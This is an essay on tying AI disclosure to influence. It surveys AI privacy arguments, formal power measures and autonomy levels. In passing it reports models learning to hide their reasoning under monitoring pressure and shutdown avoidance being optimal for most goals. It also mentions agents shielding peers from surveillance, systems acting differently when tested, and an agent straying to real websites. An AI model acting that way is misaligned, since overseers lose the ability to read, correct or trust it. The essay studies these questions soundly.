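# Measuring the autonomy and influence of AI systems as a basis for proportional transparency

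## What it would mean for an AI system's privacy to shrink as its influence grows

Proportional transparency is the idea that the more influence an AI system has, the more its developer should disclose about it and the more of its reasoning and inner workings other people should be able to read. A similar rule already applies to public officials. Private citizens in the United States need not publish what they own, but the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires senior federal officials to file financial reports that anyone may read, according to *Public Financial Disclosure*, from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE). The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports* explains that these reports cover holdings, transactions, income and gifts, and much of the same for spouses and dependent children. Certain other employees,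 such as those with discretion over contracts, grants or licences, file reports that the public cannot see and that leave out the value of their assets, according to OGE's *Confidential Financial Disclosure*. Even senior officials keep some privacy. A federal appeals court upheld part of the 1978 Act but still spoke of officials' "interests in financial privacy", according to a Department of Justice opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* describes a later case in which senior employees challenged the posting of their reports online and a court in Maryland recognised limits to disclosure.

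The rule is workable for officials because their rank and duties serve as a measure of their influence, and because they had private finances before they took office. An AI system has no rank, and the obvious substitutes (how independently it acts, what it is permitted to do, how many people use it, how much computing was used to train it) can put the same systems in quite different orders. It is also unclear whether an AI system has any privacy to lose.

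### What there is to read, and who reads it

An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions through software tools or machines as well as producing text, usually leaves an action log, which records things such as the emails it sent, the files it changed and the payments it made. It may also have a memory, a store of notes it keeps between sessions. Many models produce written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. A model also has internals, the numerical states inside it while it runs, and weights, the numbers set by training that stay the same between conversations.

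In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the judgements people make at particular moments from the beliefs they hold even while asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, the momentary attitudes would be in the internals and the standing ones in the weights. Opening the internals would then be something like reading what a person is thinking now, and opening the weights something like searching everything the person believes.

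Chalmers describes a goal he calls "thought logging", which is to keep a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Nobody could do this very well when he wrote. Researchers can often detect which concepts are active inside a model, but that isn't enough to identify a thought. For example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. Written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it is often inaccurate about the process that led to the answer, and it leaves a lot out.

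Developers still read what they can. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that monitoring written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour, and that models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore put no such pressure on the reasoning of its two gpt-oss models, so that other developers could monitor it too. It also told those developers not to show users raw reasoning without filtering or summarising it, since it can contain invented content and language outside OpenAI's policies. This restriction is for the users' sake, not the model's. Because OpenAI released the weights of both models, anyone with suitable hardware can run them and inspect everything inside. AI systems do some of the reading too, since safety protocols often use one model to check another, as *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent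 Systems* (2026) points out.

Unlike an official, who starts with privacy and gives up part of it, an AI system starts with almost none, at least from its developer. Its privacy could shrink as its influence grows only if somebody first granted it some. In practice, the principle would mean granting privacy to systems with little influence and giving influential ones less or none.

An AI system's privacy is different from the privacy of the people whose data passes through it. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of 13 models, found that their written reasoning often contained a lot of personal data. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) measured such leaks by giving models access to protected records about third parties. In all four model families that could reason in writing, some replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning; the share ranged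 from 3% to 49%. Switching on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's replies that leaked protected information in the final answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies then leaked it in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly change how often they leaked it only there.

That is a good reason to restrict who reads the reasoning, but the restriction would protect people, as locking up a clinic's appointment book does. AI privacy here means limits, set for the system's own sake, on who may read its reasoning, memory or internals.

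### Whether an AI system has a privacy interest

Chalmers separates human privacy from the privacy of AI systems. Logging a person's thoughts without consent would violate that person's rights, and logging an AI system's thoughts could expose the person using it. Few people think current AI systems have privacy rights of their own, because on the standard view they are not conscious and do not matter for their own sake. But Chalmers thinks it entirely possible that some future systems will be conscious and fully reflective rational agents, arguably with a moral status like that of humans. Thought logging might then violate their rights, and people would have to weigh that violation against benefits such as preventing harm to humans. Chalmers says that striking this balance will be "nontrivial" but does not say how to do it. Proportional transparency is one way, giving more weight to the benefits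 for humans as a system's influence grows.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility of AI systems becoming moral patients, beings that matter morally for their own sake, by around 2035. A system might qualify by being conscious or by being "robustly agentic", with certain forms of planning and reasoning that could suffice for moral status. They take no position on what humans would owe such a system, including whether they would owe it privacy.

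In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) imagine Emma, software that reproduces the workings of a human brain. The company that built her tests and corrects her, and constantly monitors her behaviour and thoughts. She has not consented to the monitoring, because the company usually has to hide it from her to learn how she thinks when she believes nobody is watching. The engineers might eventually shape her mind so that she would consent if asked, but Bradley and Saad reply that consent based on earlier deception and brainwashing is itself objectionable. They conclude that the monitoring probably wrongs Emma as total surveillance would wrong the citizens of a futuristic totalitarian state. The argument is persuasive about Emma, but much of its force comes from her having a human sort of mind, with human reasons to object to being watched. Bradley and Saad mean their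 challenges to cover any system that merits moral consideration, including advanced successors of today's language models, whose resemblance to humans is much less certain.

In their 2025 paper *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims see surveillance as one of the points where the two goals conflict. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, following this literature, lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as standard tools for controlling AI that also seem to harm a system with welfare. An agent that saw them as harms might try to shield other agents from monitoring, though nobody has yet established that link in current models. Some experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also expected safety and welfare to conflict. Others wanted to pursue welfare through safety, because they thought humans would not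 grant AI systems rights that burden humans unless humans also benefited.

The closest thing to proportional transparency in this literature comes from *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, in which Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively propose that rights such as freedom of speech and freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this to the way campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations. Such laws limit how far money can multiply the effect of speech without removing the right to speak. A human thought harms nobody until someone acts on it, but Bostrom and Shulman think that this could fail to hold for an AI. A powerful enough system might create conscious beings within its own mind and mistreat them there, and regulators might have to monitor even its private thought to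 prevent that.

They also suggest how an inspection could leave most privacy intact. A digital inspector with full access would report only whether it had found criminal activity, then discard its memories of everything else. Anyone could check the inspector's source code. Privacy would then depend on how much the inspector disclosed, so an influential system might face a thorough search while outsiders learned a single fact about it.

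They also propose that an AI with a high potential to become superhumanly capable and to shape world events may have additional claims to moral consideration, and that people may owe compensation to systems they restrict for public safety. If that is right, a system's growing influence would weaken its claim to privacy but strengthen its claim to compensation.

The case against AI privacy can rest on any of several doubts about AI consciousness. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, saw little reason to believe that any existing system was conscious, and they describe researchers who doubt that conventional computers ever could be. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness requires life, because the brain's constant prediction of its surroundings is continuous with the way living cells maintain themselves. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith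 points to large, diffuse patterns of electrical activity that depend on the brain's chemistry and are hard to reproduce in other materials. If either of them is right, and moral status depends on consciousness, the AI systems in a data centre have no privacy to invade, however much influence they have.

Even if they are wrong and some AI system is conscious, it does not follow that the system has an interest in privacy. Butlin and Lappas note that moral patients can have very different claims on us, and they list surveillance among the open questions. A dog can suffer, and it is wrong to hurt one for no reason, but hardly anyone thinks a camera in the kitchen wrongs the dog. People want privacy partly because exposure embarrasses them, gives others power over them and makes them conform. An AI system might have some counterpart to these reasons, or it might not care at all about being observed.

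Misplaced concern would also have drawbacks. Butlin and Lappas warn that efforts on behalf of systems that are not in fact moral patients could misdirect money and political energy, slow down useful technology and, at worst, lead to severe neglect of human welfare. Keeping a system's reasoning private has a more specific drawback, since a developer may miss misbehaviour that reading it would have revealed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety researchers should not ignore welfare, because welfare-like states, if AI systems have them, will affect behaviour whatever their moral importance. The paper contrasts this with an attitude many safety researchers could reasonably adopt, which is to leave welfare to the ethicists and get on with safety while the question of moral status stays open.

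Long and colleagues do not think caution settles the matter, since mistaking a moral patient for a thing, or the reverse, could do grave harm. The sceptics still have the stronger case about the systems in use today, because none of this work identifies a current system with an interest in going unread, and there is direct evidence that reading helps. Confidence either way about later systems would be rash. A measure of influence has some use even to a thorough sceptic, because opening a system to outsiders gives up some trade secrecy and user privacy and takes inspectors' time. It seems sensible to accept those burdens where a system matters most, though some object to tying disclosure to influence at all.

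### Influence and its near neighbours

From here on, influence means the difference between what happens with a system and what would have happened without it. Power is the capacity to have influence, whether or not the system uses it. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. Capability is what a system can do when tested, regardless of what its operator allows in use.

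Autonomy, capability, power and influence often differ. A thermostat is highly autonomous but affects only one room. A model that handles bank transfers flawlessly in a test has the capability to move money, but it has no power over anyone's money until somebody connects it to a bank. Financial disclosure law is based on something close to power, since officials must file because of the post they hold, even if they do nothing in it all year. Bostrom and Shulman's proposition about freedom of thought depends on superhuman capability, so neither it nor disclosure law is quite a rule about influence.

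The term "autonomy" needs care because moral philosophers use it to mean something closer to self-government than to acting without human involvement. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy in this sense can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. The two senses can therefore support opposite conclusions, since a system that governs itself may have a claim to be left alone, while people have more reason to inspect a system that acts with no person involved.

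### Three invented systems

Three examples will make the differences easier to follow. All three are invented, and so are their figures.

The first is a chat assistant with 100 million users that can only produce text. It has very little autonomy, because it does nothing until a person writes to it, and a person has to carry out anything it suggests. Its influence could still be large. If one user in a thousand made a different medical or financial decision because of it, that would be 100,000 people. The number would be far smaller if most of them would have got the same advice from a rival assistant.

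The second is a purchasing agent that may spend 2 million dollars a month, or 24 million a year, for a single company without approval. It has high autonomy within that limit, and hardly anyone outside the company has heard of it. Its influence is harder to measure than its spending power, because only the difference between its purchases and those a human buyer would have made counts, and a human might have ordered most of the same goods from the same suppliers.

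The third is a research agent that works only inside the laboratory that built it. It took more computing power to train than either of the others, so it is probably the most capable of the three. It has no customers and no budget of its own. If it helps to design later models, it may eventually affect everyone who uses them, and counting its current users would not capture that influence.

An official's influence and private life belong to the same person, but an AI system's influence and privacy may not belong to the same entity. The chat assistant has one model, the trained network, but many thousands of copies of it may be running at once, each in its own conversation. The deployment, meaning the product as a whole, influences 100 million people, while a single copy that helps one person word a letter of complaint has almost no influence. If a rule opened every copy's reasoning to inspection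 because of the deployment's total influence, each copy would lose its privacy largely because of what the others do.

Whether that would be unfair depends on what holds the privacy interest, if anything does. Bradley and Saad treat the many versions of Emma that her makers create and delete as distinct persons, and on that view each copy would have its own complaint. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities collectively, as a person today is responsible for what they did last year. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* raises the possibility that agents that help and make sacrifices for one another regard the whole group as their "self". If the privacy interest belonged to the group, the interest and the influence would at least have the same holder.

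## Definitions of power and what a usable measure must do

Political scientists and mathematicians quantified power long before anyone wanted to rank AI systems by it, and AI researchers have since added their own definitions. Four of these definitions are precise enough to calculate with. They measure slightly different things, and all four require information that is hard to get about a system in everyday use.

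### Dahl's difference between two probabilities

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but nobody would call that power. A policeman who sends the traffic left or right at a junction does have power, because most of the drivers would have gone straight on. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B "would not otherwise do". The amount of power, M, is a difference between two probabilities:

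M = P(B does x if A acts) − P(B does x if A does not act)

Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. Dahl's measure of power, M, is the difference between the two, 0.3. In another example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a polite request makes no difference. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99%, so M for the threat is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request that his son mow the lawn makes the son go swimming instead. Dahl meant the definition for relations among people, but M doesn't depend on the intentions of whoever exercises the power, so it can be applied to an AI system without settling whether the system has intentions.

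Of the four definitions, this one is closest to influence as the difference a system makes. Suppose the invented chat assistant recommends seeing a doctor to users with a certain symptom, and 30 in every 100 go, 28 of whom would have gone anyway. M is then 0.02. The developer can find out the 30 fairly easily but not the 28, because nobody can observe the same people without the assistant. The developer could withhold the advice from a random group of users, but some of them would ask a rival assistant, so the result depends on whether "does not act" means no advice or somebody else's advice. The experiment also wouldn't measure the assistant's influence on decisions about mortgages or divorces.

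Dahl had similar trouble with much better records. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and tax votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the senator's own vote as a stand-in. But a vote is always for or against, so they could not see what the Senate did when a senator did nothing, which the definition requires. The method also makes a senator who guesses which side will win and votes with it look as influential as one who decided the outcome, which Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. An AI system that recommends whatever its users were about to do would look influential for the same reason.

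### The Banzhaf index

Suppose shareholders A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index is based on how often each voter is critical, meaning that the motion passes with that vote and fails without it:

share of voter i = (winning combinations in which i is critical) ÷ (the same count added up over all voters)

Three combinations win: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical in all of them, B only in the first and C only in the second. That makes five critical votes, so the shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power. Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, calls this a famous example, and similar cases occur in real parliaments. In a calculation for the Scottish Parliament from Moravian University, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens both have an index of 11.1%, although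 the Liberal Democrats have 14 more seats.

Resources are not the same as power, so ranking AI systems by their budgets or by the computing used to build them may misrepresent how powerful they are.

The Banzhaf index is in effect Dahl's measure with assumed voting behaviour in place of data. HKUST's *Mathematics and Social Choice Theory*, a set of lecture notes, shows that a version of the index gives the probability that a voter decides the outcome when everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to say yes or no. For the three shareholders, this probability is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Dahl's M has the same values under the same assumption about how the other shareholders vote.

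Applying a voting power index to an AI system requires a written rule for making a decision. For example, a company might pay an invoice if two out of three approve it: an AI system, a fraud filter and a clerk. Each has a third of the power according to the index. If the clerk always copies the AI system, the AI system decides every invoice, but its index is still a third. According to HKUST's notes, no mathematical theory will reveal the effects of persuasion, party loyalty or bribes, and the same applies to deference to a computer. The calculation can also take a long time, because each additional voter doubles the number of combinations, and 30 voters have over a billion. The bigger obstacle is that AI systems mostly do things other than vote.

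### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005, for agents that act on their surroundings and observe the results. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it means the most information, in bits, that a sender can get through a line. Here the agent's actions are the message and its later observations are what arrives:

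empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S)

A stands for the actions, S for the later observation, and I(A; S) for their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows, in a lemma adapted from earlier work, that when every action has a single result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If someone locks it in one room and it can do nothing else, it has 0 bits, regardless of its intelligence.

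The calculation requires knowing the effects of every possible sequence of actions, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. A chat assistant can write far more different replies than that, and their effects depend on what readers do next, which nobody can model in full.

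Even a perfect calculation of empowerment might be misleading, because empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone cares about them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a human has three moves and might have any one of four goals. A robot can let the human flip seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. The human flips one switch or none at each move, so there are eight options per move, and the human's empowerment over three moves is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If the robot instead freezes the switches and opens the way to the goals, the human can attain whichever goal they like, but their empowerment is only 3.70 bits. Similarly, an assistant that can word the same answer in a million ways would have high empowerment even if the choice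 of wording made no difference to anyone.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They write their measure in capitals. A goal is represented by a reward function, which attaches a number to every possible state of the world. For each goal R, one works out V*, the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ for each step of delay. POWER averages this over many possible goals:

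POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent starts in, which it can't control, and the fraction in front scales the total back to the size of a single step's reward. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, which the agent can't leave, its reward averages 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, the average rises to 2/3, and with three to choose from it is 3/4. Shutdown is a dead end, and the paper proves that in many environments avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals.

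Calculating POWER requires a complete map of the states and how they lead to one another, and a list of goals with a weight for each. The result depends heavily on which goals are listed. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, then the dead end has the highest POWER. The formula also assumes that the agent plays perfectly, and Turner and colleagues concede that this can give odd results. For example, some choice of numbers would win a person the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win it.

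This is a serious problem for rating AI systems. A weak model and a highly capable one with access to the same bank account have the same POWER, because the formula includes only what a perfect agent could do from that position. Classical empowerment has the same defect. Both measures describe the position a system is in, so replacing the system with another in the same position would not change the score.

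### Recent attempts to measure AI and human power

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) avoids that defect by measuring the actions an agent actually takes. Its method, EELMA, uses only text records of what the agent observed, did and later observed, so it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. EELMA trains a small neural network to predict later observations with and without information about the agent's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the agent's "effective empowerment".

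On two simple puzzles where the true value could be calculated, the estimates followed it closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. On realistic websites, agents with higher scores were generally more successful in three of the four groups of tasks. In another test, GPT-4o had to find a hidden username and password to get into a shop's administration pages, and it succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (True values can't be negative; the minus sign comes from the approximation.) So the method may be able to detect when an agent gains access to something important.

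Empowerment scores can also be misleadingly high. On a set of customer service tasks that nearly all the models failed, the smallest models scored highest because they made up tool calls and got back many different error messages. One model scored well on tasks involving a copy of Reddit because in 40% of its attempts it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Nearly all of a chat assistant's influence is indirect influence over others' beliefs and decisions, which Song and colleagues say empowerment does not capture.

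Another weakness of the formula is that an agent's effective empowerment is zero in any situation where it always does the same thing, because its action then adds nothing to the prediction. A system that rejected every loan application from one town would score zero for doing so, whatever happened to the applicants.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure the power of people instead. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability C that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced for any delay. The person's power, in bits, is

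I = log₂ (the sum over goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2. At that value, someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. The exponent reflects a judgement that reliable options are worth much more than doubtful ones. Because C depends on how people actually behave, having too many options to cope with can reduce a person's power, whereas it would raise their empowerment.

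Heitzig and Potham designed this as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but an inspector could in principle use it to rate them by comparing how much power people have with and without a system running. That comparison would measure influence in the full sense, but it would require a model of the world and of how people behave given each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation to later work. They tested an earlier version on a small simulated grid in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025).

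Measuring human power alone would not be enough, because a system can increase people's power while increasing its own even more. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. The hypothetical research agent could do the same, and a measure of human power would show an improvement.

### Power held and influence exercised

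Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, but his example shows why it helps to separate them. A President whose appeal would raise a bill's chance of passing by 0.3 has power over the Senate, but if he never makes an appeal, he has no influence on its votes. If he appeals for ten such bills, about three more of them pass than otherwise would. The Banzhaf index, classical empowerment and POWER measure the power an agent holds. EELMA comes closer to measuring the influence an agent exercises, but it compares the agent's actions with one another and not with what would happen without the agent.

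Rules for both public and confidential financial disclosure by officials are based on power, since the duty to file comes with the post. This is practical because an official's post is known on the first day, while influence shows up later, if at all. It also means nobody has to prove what would have happened with someone else in the job.

A rule for AI systems could take the same shortcut and use power as a proxy for influence, because power is easier to measure. This looks sensible for the hypothetical purchasing agent. Its limit of 2 million dollars a month is known as soon as the company installs it, while its influence might take a year to work out and would still be open to dispute. But the rule would treat a cautious agent that never uses most of its limit the same as a reckless one with the same limit.

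The shortcut works badly for the chat assistant, which has no permissions but may have a great deal of influence. It resembles Harry Hopkins or Sherman Adams, presidential aides whom Dahl mentions because their part in decisions was unclear. He thought a record of who took which position first would clarify much of it. An assistant's conversations are a record of that kind, although they belong partly to its users.

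### What kind of scale a disclosure rule needs

An ordinal scale gives only an order. A four-star film ranks above a three-star film, but nobody can say by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal differences, but zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10.

Existing scales for AI agents are mostly ordinal. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They say the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy, and they propose grades adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, starting at "A.0" for no autonomy. The steps between these grades may not be equal in size.

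Formulas with decimal places can give a false impression here. In the simplest case, an agent can move at once to any of several states and stay there, and both empowerment and POWER depend only on how many states there are:

| States to choose from | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |

Empowerment and POWER give exactly the same ranking, but with different distances between the ranks. Going from four states to eight adds as much empowerment as going from one to two, but only about half as much POWER. No experiment could show which distances are right, because they come from the choice of formula.

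A disclosure rule can work with just a ranking. The rules for US officials sort people into three groups (no report, a confidential report, a public report), which requires only a way to tell who belongs above each line. A threshold, meaning a value above which a duty begins, works the same way for AI systems. Someone still has to decide where to set the threshold, because no scale can determine that.

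A literally proportional rule would need a ratio scale. Inspectors could read 2% of one system's written reasoning and 4% of another's, but that would make sense only if the second system had twice the influence. It is also unclear how the rule would cover different kinds of access, since opening a model's internals is not some multiple of opening its action log. "Proportional" is best understood loosely, to mean that a system with more influence must disclose at least as much as one with less.

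Grades that only rank systems, however, cannot be added up. If each of a thousand copies of a system has a grade of B, we can't work out from those grades whether the whole deployment deserves an A. Any rule that requires a total for the deployment needs a measure with a true zero and equal steps.

### Five tests for a usable measure

A measure of influence used to set disclosure requirements should track influence, rank systems, be available to outsiders, describe the system as well as its operator, and be hard to game. None of the four definitions meets all five criteria for AI systems in general.

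A proxy such as a spending limit can track influence, but only so far as it supports inferences about how people respond to the system. Dahl sets the same condition on comparing actors' power by studying their resources. A proxy is a guess until someone has checked that it correctly ranks some cases where an experiment can measure the difference a system makes.

It is often hard to say which of two systems has more power. Dahl can get ten students to come to a Friday exam they would rather miss, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks no one can say who has more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. Some systems can still be compared, since an agent that can do everything another can and also send payments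 has at least as much power. But a chat assistant and a purchasing agent can't be compared this way, because their abilities hardly overlap.

Formal measures can disagree even on very simple problems. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each, and compared which situation was best for a person according to empowerment and according to "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. The same situation was best by both measures 57.8% of the time, even though the researchers had left out the features most likely to make the measures diverge.

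A usable measure must rely on what can be observed from outside a system. If measuring influence required reading a system's reasoning and internals, every system would have to lose its privacy so that inspectors could find out which ones should. Disclosure law avoids this problem because a cabinet secretary can be identified by her public office, without anyone inspecting her bank account.

The problem is a real one for some published measures. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give each AI agent an autonomy profile with four components, each between 0 and 1. One of them, epistemic autonomy, is

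1 − I(agent's beliefs; supervisor's beliefs) ÷ H(agent's beliefs)

where H is the total uncertainty about what the agent believes. Another compares the agent's preferences over outcomes with its supervisor's. Both would require something close to mind reading in a deployed system. A third component, social autonomy, only requires counting messages. It divides the number the agent sent to other agents on its own initiative by the number of all such messages plus one, so an agent that sent 30 unprompted and 9 on instruction scores 30/40, or 0.75. That can come from an action log.

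Bostrom and Shulman's idea of a digital inspector that reports one fact and forgets the rest would reduce the circularity, since the inspector could report only a score, but it would still have to examine every system. This problem will matter in practice only once somebody grants a system meaningful privacy.

Outside measures also intrude on people's privacy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how two statistics from interaction logs could help monitor how much power users keep. The first is how often people get what they wanted, and the second is how many of their possible goals a typical outcome would have satisfied anyway. To calculate the first, someone has to know what each person wanted.

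The test about operators is the most debatable. Dahl describes a company president whose officials comply at once with every policy he announces. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. An AI agent could be in either man's position. One way to find out which is to replace the model and keep the operator, tools and budget the same. If the purchasing agent still buys the same goods from the same suppliers with the new model, the influence belongs to the company.

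An official is expected to make disclosures even though her power also comes with the office, but she could have turned the job down. An AI system does not choose where it is deployed, so if it has a privacy interest at all, something about the system itself should justify overriding that interest. Someone who doubts that it has one can give this test less weight, because inspection may protect the public just as well whether the danger comes from the model or from its operator.

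Developers and operators will have reasons to want a low score. A company could replace its purchasing agent with 20 agents that may each spend 100,000 dollars a month, and none of them would look important. Regulators could respond by counting agents together if they serve the same operator and purpose. EELMA's known errors mostly push scores up, which matters less here, but predictable behaviour lowers them without making an agent less influential. A randomised experiment is harder to cheat because the straightforward way to lower the result is to make less difference. But a system that could detect the experiment might behave differently while it ran.

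## Levels of autonomy set by design

Researchers and regulators often grade automated systems by autonomy level, a number that indicates how much a system does without a person. The idea is older than modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, and human factors researchers later refined the scale, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The best-known scale today, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), rates cars from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the car does all of it in any conditions.

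Britain already ties legal duties to the automation of cars. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer is liable for how a car behaves while it drives itself, not the person in the driving seat. The Act also requires companies to share safety data with public authorities and insurers. The paper proposes a similar approach for AI agents, with five levels of autonomy. Users are mainly responsible up to level 3, and developers take on more responsibility at levels 4 and 5. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether the British approach works, since no self-driving cars were in use on British roads at the time of writing.

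### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names its five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, it describes a hypothetical agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user's request is also the same, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

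At level 1, the user is an operator and does the planning. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts to analyse a dataset. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at this level.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. For example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, such as when it starts inventing references. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser for people, is an example of a level 2 agent.

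At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and the user comments but may have no way to edit the output or take control. For example, if the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis begins, the agent removes the analysis from its plan and presents the new version. It also asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. Google's Gemini Deep Research is at this level.

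At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It contacts the user only when it needs a password or other access, or approval for a consequential action. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a casual, bulleted format itself and asks only for approval. Devin, a software engineering agent, is an example of a level 4 agent.

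At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent writes the whole report, changing its plan as it meets obstacles, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues give the AI Scientist, a system for automated research, as an example. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that using one might be justified in a sealed environment or where human help would make the result worse.

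All five versions could produce much the same report. If an economist then changed a forecast because of it, the agent's influence would be much the same at every level. The level affects influence only to the extent that the user would have done something differently if given the chance.

### Ladders that rate the system

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, adapted from the driving levels, describe how much the system does independently and what its principal, the person or group it acts for, still has to do.

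| Number | SAE driving level | Grade for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving | A.0: the system acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | The car has one automated system to assist the driver | A.1: the system does a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | The car combines automated functions, but the driver stays engaged | A.2: the system does a range of tasks, and the principal must be ready to take control |
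| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over | A.3: the system does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | The car drives itself in certain conditions and needs no driver there | A.4: the system does all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them |
| 5 | The car drives itself in all conditions | A.5: the system does all tasks without oversight or control |

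Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't regard A.5 as a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

The grades are harder to apply to agents than to cars, because driving is a fairly definite set of tasks with a clear driver, while a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks. Whether the agent does "most" of its tasks therefore depends on who writes the list.

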